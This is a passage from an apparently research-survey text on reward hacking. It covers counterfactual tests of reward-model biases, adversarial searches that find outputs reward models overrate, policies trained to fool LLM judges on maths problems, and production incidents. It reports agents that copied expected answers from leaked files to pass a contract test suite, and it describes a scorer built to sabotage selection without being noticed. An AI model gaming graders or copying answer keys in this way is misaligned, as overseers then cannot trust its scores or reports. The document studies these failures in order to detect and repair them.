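The rule still has a gap, because the researchers applied it to the reward model and the judge separately. For the feature of encouraging a conspiracy believer to gather evidence, one rewriter's edits gained 2.08 points of reward, but the judge slightly favoured them (0.55). Another's edits did badly with the judge (0.11) but gained no reward (−0.17). Only the third rewriter produced edits that the reward model scored higher and the judge rejected. Likewise, only one rewriter's edits met both conditions for the feature of describing mistakes that get people caught. The other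 eight biases have better support.

### Why an edit may change more than the named feature

A counterfactual pair isolates a feature only if nothing else changes, which is hard to arrange with text. He and colleagues give an example using the question "Why can cattle fly?", where the feature under test was answering directly before giving context. One reply was muddled and suggested at one point that cattle have wings. When the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly." at the front, the score rose by 2.7 points. But the new sentence also gave a clear, correct answer, which the reply had lacked, so part of the increase was probably for correctness. In another reply that was already correct, moving the answer towards the end lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

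Several of the Skywork results may have a similar problem. Many of the original answers to unethical requests and conspiracy theories were bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding a checklist or a suggestion of professional help lengthens a five-word answer to two or three sentences. The score might rise because of the new sentence's content, or because the reward model gives bare refusals low scores and any relevant addition would raise the score. An examiner could check by adding a neutral sentence of the same length, as with the padded answers in the quiz example. This objection doesn't apply to triple spaces, because they add no words.

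The rewriter can also change the score in ways unrelated to the feature. Suppose its general polish adds 0.3 points to any response, and the feature itself is worth 0.5. Adding the feature then raises the score by 0.8, while removing it from another response lowers the score by only 0.2, because the polish adds 0.3 back. The average of the two is 0.5, the true value. Comparing untouched originals with edited versions, as Wang and colleagues mostly did, leaves the effect of the polish in the result. An earlier method called RATE, which He and colleagues cite, corrects for this with a double rewrite, in which a model adds the feature and then removes it, so that both versions being compared have been through the rewriter.

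He and colleagues add the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the first score rises and the second falls. If polish raises the score both times, it can't make a description pass on its own. The test's weakness is that it uses only the direction of each change and ignores the size. In the invented example, a feature that adds 0.2 to the score would fail, because the edit that removes it would raise the score by 0.1. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a meaningless description would pass a quarter of the time.

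The researchers also trained their explainer with this test, rewarding it for descriptions that passed. On 300 new pairs scored by the reward model FsfairX, 48% of their best explainer's descriptions passed, compared with 36% when they simply asked GPT-4o. About half of the plausible explanations still failed even after this training.

Checks suggest that the edits usually make the intended change. Wang and colleagues showed a language model some pairs and asked it what had changed, and in 93% of cases its answer essentially matched the intended feature. Ravuru and Srivastava had a person review 100 edits, of which 98 had removed the feature and 94 had kept the correct label. But scorers are being tested because they react to things that readers would ignore, so a checker can also overlook a change that strongly affects the score. When two of the Skywork rewriters edited the same response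 for the same feature, the score changes correlated at only about 0.5. The average over many pairs and rewriters is therefore much more reliable than any single pair.

### A pattern in the data or in the model

A feature may be common among high-scoring or preferred outputs even if the scorer doesn't use it. Ravuru and Srivastava separate features that text classifiers use from those that are only common. Their main task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, sentence pairs that share many words tend to be labelled "follows", and pairs with a negation such as "never" in the second sentence tend to be labelled "contradicts". A classifier can score well by using these shortcuts without understanding either sentence.

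Their search narrowed 625 proposed patterns to 10 that were strongly associated with a label. They had a language model edit each pattern out of sample texts without changing the correct label, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. Nine of the ten patterns passed this test for a classifier built on the language model BERT, and six passed for one built on RoBERTa. Three patterns involving negation or words such as "always" affected BERT's predictions by 7 to 10 percentage points but had little effect on RoBERTa's. Both classifiers were trained on the same data, so examining the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

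The pattern with the strongest association failed the test for both classifiers. It pairs a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second, and it multiplied the odds of a "contradicts" label by ten. Ravuru and Srivastava take this failure as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a classifier relies on the pattern. But they had only 27 edited texts for this pattern, and the estimated fall of 7.4 points was about as large as for some patterns that passed, so the test may have been too small. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence for their claim.

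None of the film-review patterns, which were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", passed the test. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words. The result shows the classifier doesn't depend on those particular words, but it may well depend on their synonyms. The test comes out negative almost by design for features that are part of the target, which is useful when looking for unintended preferences.

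Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of their method on RewardBench 2, comparing its preferred responses with its rejected ones. On safety questions, the presence of an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted whether a response was preferred or rejected. On factual questions, section headers were associated with preferred responses. On questions with several correct answers, responses much longer than the prompt tended to be rejected. No pattern remained in one of the benchmark's six parts.

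The researchers found shortcuts in the benchmark. A reward model that favours section headers could gain marks on the factual questions without judging the facts, and one that favours long answers could lose marks elsewhere. The researchers describe these results as recovering known reward model biases, but this overstates them because no reward model was tested. The patterns are good candidates for testing on a real scorer with counterfactual pairs.

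### Training on the named features

A tested description can also guide a repair. He et al. looked for biases in three reward models, using 50 pairs of responses for each. They kept a description only if it passed the two-way edit test and people had preferred the response that the reward model scored lower. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six features: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own context, widening the scope of the answer, assertive wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

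Requiring disagreement with people focuses the search on pairs the reward model got wrong, but it doesn't show that people object to the feature. They may have chosen the other response because it was correct, and barely noticed the polished language. The judge in the Skywork study gives more direct evidence because it compares two versions of the same response, though the judge is a language model, not a person. Fifty pairs is also a small sample, so a pattern could appear by chance, and neither of the two conditions guards against that.

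To repair the reward model, the researchers had GPT-4o add one of the features to the rejected response in existing comparisons. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model that the feature doesn't make a worse answer better. They mixed 528 to 811 of these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench measure resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench measures general judging ability.

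| Reward model | Further training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Half targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Half targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
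| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Half targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Training on ordinary pairs also produced more than half of each improvement on RewardHackBench, so comparing with untrained models overstates what the named features contributed. The gains on JudgeBiasBench are more convincing for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, where the targeted pairs added four to five points beyond the gain from ordinary pairs. For the small Skywork model, the targeted pairs added only a few tenths of a point on either benchmark, which could easily be noise.

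The comparison also does not show whether the search for features was necessary. Padding and assertive wording were already known faults before the search, and He and colleagues did not try building training pairs from biases chosen in advance, such as those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2026).

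## Searches stronger than best-of-N

Best-of-N usually misses outputs that the base policy almost never writes, such as triple-spaced text. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that such outputs are still possible in principle, because a language model normally gives some probability to every sequence of tokens (words and parts of words).

Searches stronger than best-of-N find wrongly rewarded texts by trying candidates that the base policy would not produce, or by using the scores to guide generation. These searches differ in what they vary, what access to the scorer they need, and how natural their outputs are.

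| Search | What it varies | Access it needs | Typical outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The choice among finished samples | Scores | As natural as the base policy's |
| Exhaustive search | Every possible token | Scores | Single words, word fragments, bits of code |
| Gradient-guided search | Single tokens within a text | The scorer's weights | Mostly ungrammatical |
| Controlled decoding | Each next token as a model writes | Scores for unfinished text | Readable, with odd errors |
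| Trained search | The weights of the model that writes | Scores | Anything from plain prose to gibberish |
| Prompt search | The instructions to the model that writes | Scores | Usually fluent |

### Scoring every one-word answer

An examiner can try every possible answer if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Google's Gemma 2 have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 family have about 128,000. Scoring every two-token answer would be impractical, since Gemma's vocabulary allows about 66 billion of them.

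This search finds high-scoring tokens even when language models rarely produce them. One reward model gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Few language models would give that answer, so best-of-N would probably never have revealed its high score.

That model and another from the same developer disagree about much of the vocabulary:

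| | 2B model, built on Gemma 2 | 3B model, built on Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | love, felicity, wonder, hope | freedom, love, life, opportunity |
| Among the lowest | Words for rape and murder, slurs, "Hitler" | Fragments of program code, "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

Christian and colleagues suggest that the first model's low scores come from training to avoid harm, and the second's from training to be helpful. Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary names for groups of people. The researchers attribute this to the names appearing disproportionately often in rejected responses in the training data, which taught the reward models to mark down the names themselves.

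The human reference came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 people had made 1.8 million such choices among about 7,500 items. "Black people" came 203rd in the visitors' ranking, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. "Universe" came first with visitors and 320th with the models.

The visitors compared items shown with pictures, whereas the reward models scored each item as a chatbot's answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A reasonable rater might mark down a chatbot for naming any ethnic group in reply. An examiner could test whether the models penalise all such answers or only particular groups by scoring the names of many groups as answers to the same question and checking whether some score much lower than others.

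The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.29 between the visitors and the models, which means they put about 65% of pairs of items in the same order. It averaged 0.55 between pairs of reward models, or about 78% of items paired in the same order. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. ArmoRM, the reward model that strongly favoured bold text, ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

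Reward models with similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank tokens similarly, and sharing a base model added a little to the agreement. Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they are built on. But the ten reward models form only 45 pairs, and several came from the same developer, so these data can't separate the causes of this agreement well.

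### What changes with the wording of the question

The rankings hardly changed when the question asked for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest", but asking for the "worst" did not simply reverse them. Many tokens, such as bits of code, scored low on both the "best" and the "worst" question, while a few scored high on both, including "sonder" and the noncommittal "depends". An examiner who uses only one question could misread a general tendency to score evasive answers highly as evidence of what the model rates best.

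The wording also affected which words the reward models distinguished most sharply. With "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. With "worst", five clearly showed the opposite pattern. Annotators normally mark which response is better, so Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models learn to tell good answers from excellent ones more reliably than bad answers from terrible ones. That would matter to a developer trying to steer a model away from harm.

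The researchers also report that reward models overrate common words, but the evidence for a general preference is mixed. On the "best" question, all ten models gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. But positive words are also more frequent, and after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect was statistically significant in only two models. On the "worst" question it was significant in eight. Much of the effect on the "best" question therefore probably comes from the words' meaning.

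To study longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search on the 2B model. The search starts from an arbitrary string and proposes token swaps using the reward model's gradients, which indicate how small changes inside the network would affect the score. It scores the proposals, keeps an improvement and repeats. The best single token had scored about 4.6, but answers of two or three tokens reached more than 9, helped by formatting marks. The longer answers were mostly ungrammatical and often contained emoji. Nobody would write them, but they show what the reward model responds to.

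### Steering a model one token at a time

Controlled decoding keeps the text closer to ordinary language, because a language model still proposes every word. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, use it to find bad responses that a reward model scores highly. At each step, a language model lists its five most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one with the largest value of

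score of the text so far with the token added + α × log(probability of the token)

The first term pushes the score up, and the second, weighted by the constant α, keeps the text fluent. Reward models learn to score finished responses, so the score of an unfinished response only roughly predicts its final score.

A high score is a fault only if the response is bad. To make bad responses likely, Pathmanathan and Huang draw proposals from a model trained on reversed preferences, so that it imitates the responses people rejected. To find good responses that score too low, they use a normally trained model and reverse the sign of the score in the search. A bad response counts as a failure if it outscores the preferred response to the same prompt, and a good one counts if it scores below the rejected response. As a check, the language model Gemini 2.5 rates how harmful the responses are.

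The researchers tested reward models built on Mistral 7B and trained on two safety datasets, Anthropic's HH and PKU BeaverTails. The search found good responses with low scores more often than random edits or a language model's edits to chosen attributes, both of which largely failed. The simpler methods also found bad responses with high scores, which show what a reward model wrongly rewards, and the search had no clear advantage in finding these.

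One of its finds was a refusal to help with a cyberattack on a bank. The reward model gave it −1.2, but gave 2.1 to a response that described ways to carry out the attack. The refusal is harmless but full of misspellings and random capital letters. A reward model trained on general preferences might reasonably penalise these errors, though hardly by enough to rank the refusal below the response that helps with the attack. Checking only for harmfulness doesn't settle how large the penalty should be.

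To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang made variants of the 5% of training pairs that it already ranked most confidently. They added these to the training set, making it 10% larger, and trained a new model from scratch. On average, the new model's accuracy fell less than the old model's when a language model padded the test responses, misspelled or capitalised their harmful words, or repeated harmful phrases. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be chance. When they instead trained the old model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

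### Training a model to find the faults

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train the searching model itself. They use reinforcement learning, as a developer would, but change what the model earns. A developer rewards a high score from the reward model under examination, R₁. Bukharin and colleagues also require a low score from a second reward model, R₂:

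- if R₁ is above a threshold, the model earns R₁ − λR₂
- otherwise it earns R₁ minus a large penalty

The threshold is the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt. The researchers first put both reward models on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set λ to between 8 and 12. If λ is 10, a response that scores 1.5 with the first model and −2 with the second gets 21.5, while one that scores 2 with both gets −18. Above the threshold, the search therefore mainly looks for responses that the second model scores low, rather than for the highest possible score.

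In a test with a gold model like the one Gao and colleagues used, the full method succeeded in 93% of cases. Giving both reward models equal weight reduced that to 16%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero.

A response counted as a success if it scored above average with the first reward model but at least 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold model. Ordinary reinforcement learning, run for three times as long as was useful, succeeded in only about 1 to 3% of cases. It usually produced good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

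Bukharin and colleagues then examined three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench. They now counted a search as successful if the reward model scored the search's response above another response to the same prompt, but the reference preferred the other response. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged responses to 128 prompts.

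| Reward model | Ordinary training, judged by people | Trained search, judged by people | Judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The last two columns also refer to the trained search. Llama 405B recognised only 24% of the faults in Llama-Nemotron, while people recognised 83%. Both models belong to the Llama family, so they may overrate the same outputs. An examiner who relied on this judge would have reported far fewer faults in the reward model.

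Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation. Responses that one model wrongly scored highly seldom got high scores from another.

Part of that variety follows from the design, because the search avoids any fault that the second reward model shares. If both models overrate long answers, a long, empty answer scores well with both and so counts for little in the search. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data often share faults. The method is therefore best at finding faults peculiar to one model and may miss common ones, such as a preference for length or confident tone, which best-of-N finds easily.

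To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than a response from the search. They then trained a new reward model and ran the search again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. A language model trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against the ordinary reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

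Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the responses were too similar. The whole procedure took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for ordinary training. This search no longer worked after two rounds, but a search with another second model or starting point might expose different faults.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares three things that optimisation can change. Training changes a model's weights, selection changes which samples are kept, and prompt optimisation changes the lasting instructions, examples or notes that the model reads before each task. Changes to a prompt are the easiest to inspect and undo, but a one-line change can affect every answer in ways that are hard to predict from its wording.

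Training can move a model further from its starting point than selection with a practical N, but a larger move does not necessarily exploit the scorer more severely. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worthless. The scorer wrongly gives the second output 1 point and the others 0. One new policy writes the first output 70% of the time and each of the others 15%. It is 0.28 nats from the base policy, but its average score falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy raises the second output's probability from 33% to 40%, which moves it only 0.013 nats from the base policy and raises its average score to 0.40.

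Where the scorer's errors lie therefore matters more than distance alone. A second calculation in the paper uses five outputs with fixed qualities and two faulty scorers. One overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the other overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The table gives the average true quality after optimisation, calculated from Wahi's numbers. The average before optimisation is 0.31.

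| Method | Error on rare outputs | Error on the most common output |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Free redistribution, standing in for training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Restricted redistribution, standing in for prompts | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the error is on rare outputs, best-of-8 more than doubles the average quality, and the harm appears only when N is large enough for the samples to include those outputs. When the error is on the most common output, eight samples are enough to ruin the result. The restricted method is the safest of the three strong methods in the first case but does worse than free redistribution in the second.

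None of Wahi's claims about the three methods rests on a controlled comparison with real language models. The paper reports no new experiments with such models, and it notes that the published studies used different tasks, scorers and measures. It does prove some general bounds, and its numerical examples are exact, but the five outputs are invented and the stand-ins are simple formulas.

Wahi had earlier described an incident in a production system where one prompt revision raised the share of explanations that an LLM judge approved from 23% to 80% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The incident shows that prompt optimisation can exploit a judge, but not whether training or selection would have done so more or less.

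An examiner can also combine the methods by using a prompt to make a rare feature common enough for best-of-N. Wahi notes that the KL formula then measures the distance from the prompted model, not from the model as people ordinarily use it. The examiner has to measure the feature's base rate with the same prompt, or the prompt's effect will look like an effect of the scorer.

### More failures, stranger outputs

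Pathmanathan and Huang tried a stronger search that chose among the ten most likely tokens at each step instead of five. It found more bad responses with high scores, but the text was less readable. They kept the limit at five to avoid filling the training data with meaningless responses.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an extreme search that abandons meaning altogether. A fixed, random substitution replaces the tokens in each of a policy's outputs before the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce outputs that score highly after the substitution. At the start of training, the average score was −18.2, and 1.1% of responses outscored the answer OpenAI's GPT-5 gave to the same prompt. By the end, the average was 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5, and every response outscored GPT-5's answer.

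Gibberish is clearly a bad answer, so this search needs no reference judgement to decide what is truly bad. But ordinary training would hardly ever produce gibberish. Suppose that, at each step, a base policy has a 1% chance of writing a token that makes no sense, whatever came before. A response of 100 such tokens then has a probability of 10^−200, or about e^−461. By the formula for training with a KL penalty, scoring 26 points above normal answers multiplies the response's relative frequency by e^(26β). β would have to be almost 18 before gibberish became as common as normal answers. Training with little or no penalty gives less protection.

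More natural failures are harder to confirm. Bukharin and colleagues checked how well disagreement between two reward models predicts poor quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 for responses from their trained search, but −0.05, or almost no relation, for ordinary responses. Disagreement can therefore identify bad outputs far from ordinary text, but the examiner still needs people or another good reference to identify them among the outputs users would see.

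Strange outputs can still be worth finding. The pairs that Bukharin and colleagues collected made ordinary training more stable, even though ordinary training had rarely produced such responses. Someone seeking a high mark from an automated scorer can also submit text that no language model would write.

An examiner can find out whether a strange output matters in ordinary use by testing a milder version of it. For example, the Skywork model gives high scores to responses that only repeat the prompt, so it may also overrate a good answer that begins by restating the question. Scoring counterfactual pairs with and without that opening sentence would test this on the kind of text that chatbots write every day.

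## Automated graders: LLM judges and classifiers

The searches described so far relied on scores that can nearly always go a little higher, but many automated graders return only pass or fail. For instance, an LLM judge may decide whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, or a classifier may decide whether a chatbot has complied with a harmful request. Every output that passes gets the same score, so once one candidate passes, best-of-N can't improve the score any further and returns a random candidate from those that passed.

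### Selecting with a pass/fail verdict

Suppose a grader passes 20% of the base policy's outputs to a prompt, and a feature occurs in 30% of the passes and 10% of the fails. The feature's base rate is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%, or 14%. All N candidates fail with probability 0.8^N, in which case the winner is a random fail. Otherwise it is a random pass. The feature's rate among winners is therefore

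30% − 20% × 0.8^N

This gives 22% at N = 4 and 29% at N = 16. The rate can never exceed 30%, the feature's share among passes, however strongly the judge behind the verdict favours it. The KL divergence also stops growing, at log 5, or 1.6 nats, because choosing only passes keeps a fifth of outputs. The usual formula for best-of-N already gives 3.2 nats at N = 64.

Correctness follows the same pattern. On any one prompt, as N grows, the share of winners that are correct moves steadily from the base rate towards the share of passes that are correct, so it cannot first rise and then fall. The curve flattens at large N because nearly every winner already passes and the grader scores all passes the same, so a flat curve does not show that the grader is robust.

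An examiner can still rank the passes by the probabilities behind an LLM judge's verdicts. A convenient score is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of Yes and No. A probability of 55% for Yes gives log-odds of 0.2, and 98% gives 3.9. Suppose that in the example the feature occurs in 60% of the quarter of passes with the highest log-odds and in 20% of the other passes. That still averages 30%. If the feature is also spread evenly over the fails, its rate among winners is:

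| N | Pass/fail verdict | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 22% | 23% |
| 16 | 29% | 42% |
| 64 | 30% | 58% |

Some providers do not reveal these probabilities, in which case an examiner can have the judge grade each output several times, with some randomness in its replies, and count the passes. Ten gradings give eleven possible scores, but ties at the top are still common. An output that passes 90% of the time gets ten out of ten in 35% of sets of ten gradings, and one that passes 99% of the time does so in 90%. Regrading only the tied outputs separates them with fewer gradings than grading every output a hundred times.

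A feature may raise the grader's log-odds of a pass without ever changing its verdict. If the log-odds rise from 3 to 4, for example, the output passes either way. The examiner should therefore also report how often adding the feature turns a fail into a pass. However, when developers train a model on the log-odds, the rise from 3 to 4 does increase the reward.

### Training against judges without an answer key

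*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small language models on such log-odds. It is a single-author preprint from October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code and ran the experiments under Wang's direction.

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first trained them on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems with numerical answers. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and classified the final answer as correct or incorrect. The policy's reward was the judge's log-odds, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

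Wang paired the smaller policy with seven judges and the larger one with five. Each of these 12 combinations had two to four training runs with different random seeds. The runs used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty.

To measure how far a policy exploited its judge, Wang set an acceptance threshold that let through 80% of correct answers before training. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers above that threshold. The fooled fraction is

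h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. A value of 0 means that the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than it did at the start, and 1 means that it accepts all of them. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 0.265 to about 0.86, so h was about 0.8.

The table shows five of the cells. Accuracy and acceptance are for answers to 200 problems held out from training, at the start and after 150 steps. The fooled fraction is an average over training steps 101 to 150.

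| Policy | Judge | Judge accepts | Accuracy | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |

Someone who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have reported steady progress in every row. Accuracy did not show even the early improvement that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. Across all 12 cells, the average gain in accuracy was at most four percentage points at every check.

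A weak training recipe could also explain the lack of improvement, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve earlier. The judge better explains the falls in accuracy to 25% and 2%, since accuracy did not fall like that when the answer key supplied the reward.

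Accuracy on the training samples, however, rose in 11 of the 12 cells, for example from 24% to 39% for the smaller policy with the 3B judge. These samples were random, whereas the held-out test used each model's most likely answer. Wang found that after 50 steps, accuracy had risen by 13 points on random samples but by only 0.4 on the most likely answers. Training had mostly made the policy give its usual answer more consistently, which an examiner who tracks accuracy only on training samples can mistake for learning.

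### What the accepted wrong answers look like

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave this answer 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

Wang and Claude read 220 answers that the judges had accepted but the automatic marking had called wrong. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. Most of the rest were correct or defensible answers that the marking had misjudged. Length did not explain the judges' mistakes, since in most cells the wrong answers they accepted were shorter than the ones they rejected.

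Counting surface features would therefore have revealed little. The judges tended to accept fluent solutions with one bad step, and an examiner can test for this by changing a single number in a correct solution. It is also useful to cut off the end of a solution, because the smallest judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that hit the length limit before finishing.

Some blind spots were specific to particular judges. Wang took wrong answers that the judges in the Qwen runs had accepted and gave them to a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. Answers that had exploited the smallest Qwen2.5 judge hardly worked on the Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18. Answers from runs with the two larger Qwen2.5 judges partly worked, with fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. A judge from another family would have caught many of the errors, though an answer key would have caught more.

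### Does a better judge hold out longer?

Wang compared the fooled fraction with each judge's AUC (area under the curve) before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across the 12 cells, the rank correlation between AUC and the later fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Judges with a higher AUC tended to accept fewer wrong answers after training.

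AUC is still only a rough guide. Llama 8B and Qwen2.5 3B both had an AUC of 0.84 on the smaller policy's answers, but their fooled fractions were 0.67 and 0.82. AUC averages over all the answers that the untrained policy writes, but training moves the policy towards the answers that the judge overrates.

One comparison that Wang planned in advance contradicts another explanation, that the further a judge's ability exceeds the policy's, the longer training takes to exploit the judge. The gap was larger between the 3B judge and the smaller policy than between the 7B judge and the larger policy, yet the fooled fraction reached 0.5 sooner, after about 26 steps rather than about 90.

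With only twelve cells, the correlations were too uncertain to separate the two explanations, which often make similar predictions because Wang calculated the gap partly from AUC. Cells also shared judges and policies, which makes the interval around −0.69 too narrow. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did. All the judges were tested on one kind of problem and answered without written reasoning, so the results do not show how a large judge that works through the problem first would perform.

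### Best-of-N with a classifier of mathematical reasoning

An earlier experiment, described in the LessWrong post *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, tested selection instead of training. A language model that was weak at maths wrote many solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The experimenter trained classifiers on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Each classifier picked the solution it scored highest out of n, on problems outside its training set. As n grew, the share of chosen solutions that were correct often rose and then fell.

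The fall is possible because these classifiers produce a continuous score, and the highest-scoring solutions were correct less often than those scoring slightly lower. If the experimenter had converted the scores to pass or fail, accuracy on each problem would have moved towards the share of correct solutions among those that passed, and stayed there. A pass mark can therefore limit the damage from errors at the top of the range, but it treats excellent and barely acceptable solutions alike.

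The post also describes a scorer built to do harm without being noticed. It ranks solutions by

(1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score

where the weak score comes from the ordinary classifier and the strong score from a classifier built on a much better maths model. For a small ε, the scorer nearly always follows the weak classifier and picks the worse solution only when two are almost level. Suppose two solutions have weak scores of 2.00 and 1.98 and strong scores of 3 and −3. With ε = 0.01, the second wins by 1.99 to 1.95, at a cost of only 0.02 in the weak score.

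In the experiment, a small ε considerably reduced the share of correct winners before the weak score fell noticeably. The design is artificial, as acknowledged in the post, but the result applies to any small unintended preference. When many candidates are nearly tied, such a preference can decide which one wins while barely changing the average score.

### A judge in a production system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to help the other score higher. Some of these systems reviewed contract clauses. Human reviewers had marked which clauses broke the rules and explained why, and an LLM judge decided whether the system's explanation matched the reviewers'.

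The jump in approval from 23% to 80% mentioned earlier happened in this setting. The optimiser had changed the instructions so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of keywords the judge favoured, and the text remained readable. An examiner could measure the preamble's effect by adding it to old explanations without changing anything else.

The same paper reports that a system passed all 47 cases in a contract suite when its agents could open files, but only 32 (68.1%) in a clean run without file access. The agents with access had found earlier results that contained the expected answers and copied them. The judge correctly passed answers that matched the key, so the difference did not come from the judge's preferences, and no change to the judge would have fixed the leak.

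A badly written case exposed the copying. Its answer key required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would do that, yet the agents passed the case. Wahi now includes such impossible cases on purpose and searches for leaks when a score is perfect.

The code around a judge can also raise a score for no good reason. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire grading instructions with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the expected ratings, so the program filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating. These default ratings happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

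Other errors did come from the judge. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. A human expert gave the program 1. Wahi's evidence consists of such incidents and of single runs, mostly on suites of fewer than 20 cases in private systems. It shows that these failures happen in practice, but not how common they are.

### Rubrics and their gaps

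For each prompt, a rubric replaces the single verdict with a list of criteria, such as "mentions the risk of an allergic reaction". The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Ten equally weighted criteria allow eleven different scores, so a rubric can rank some responses that a single verdict would score the same, though responses that meet every criterion still tie.

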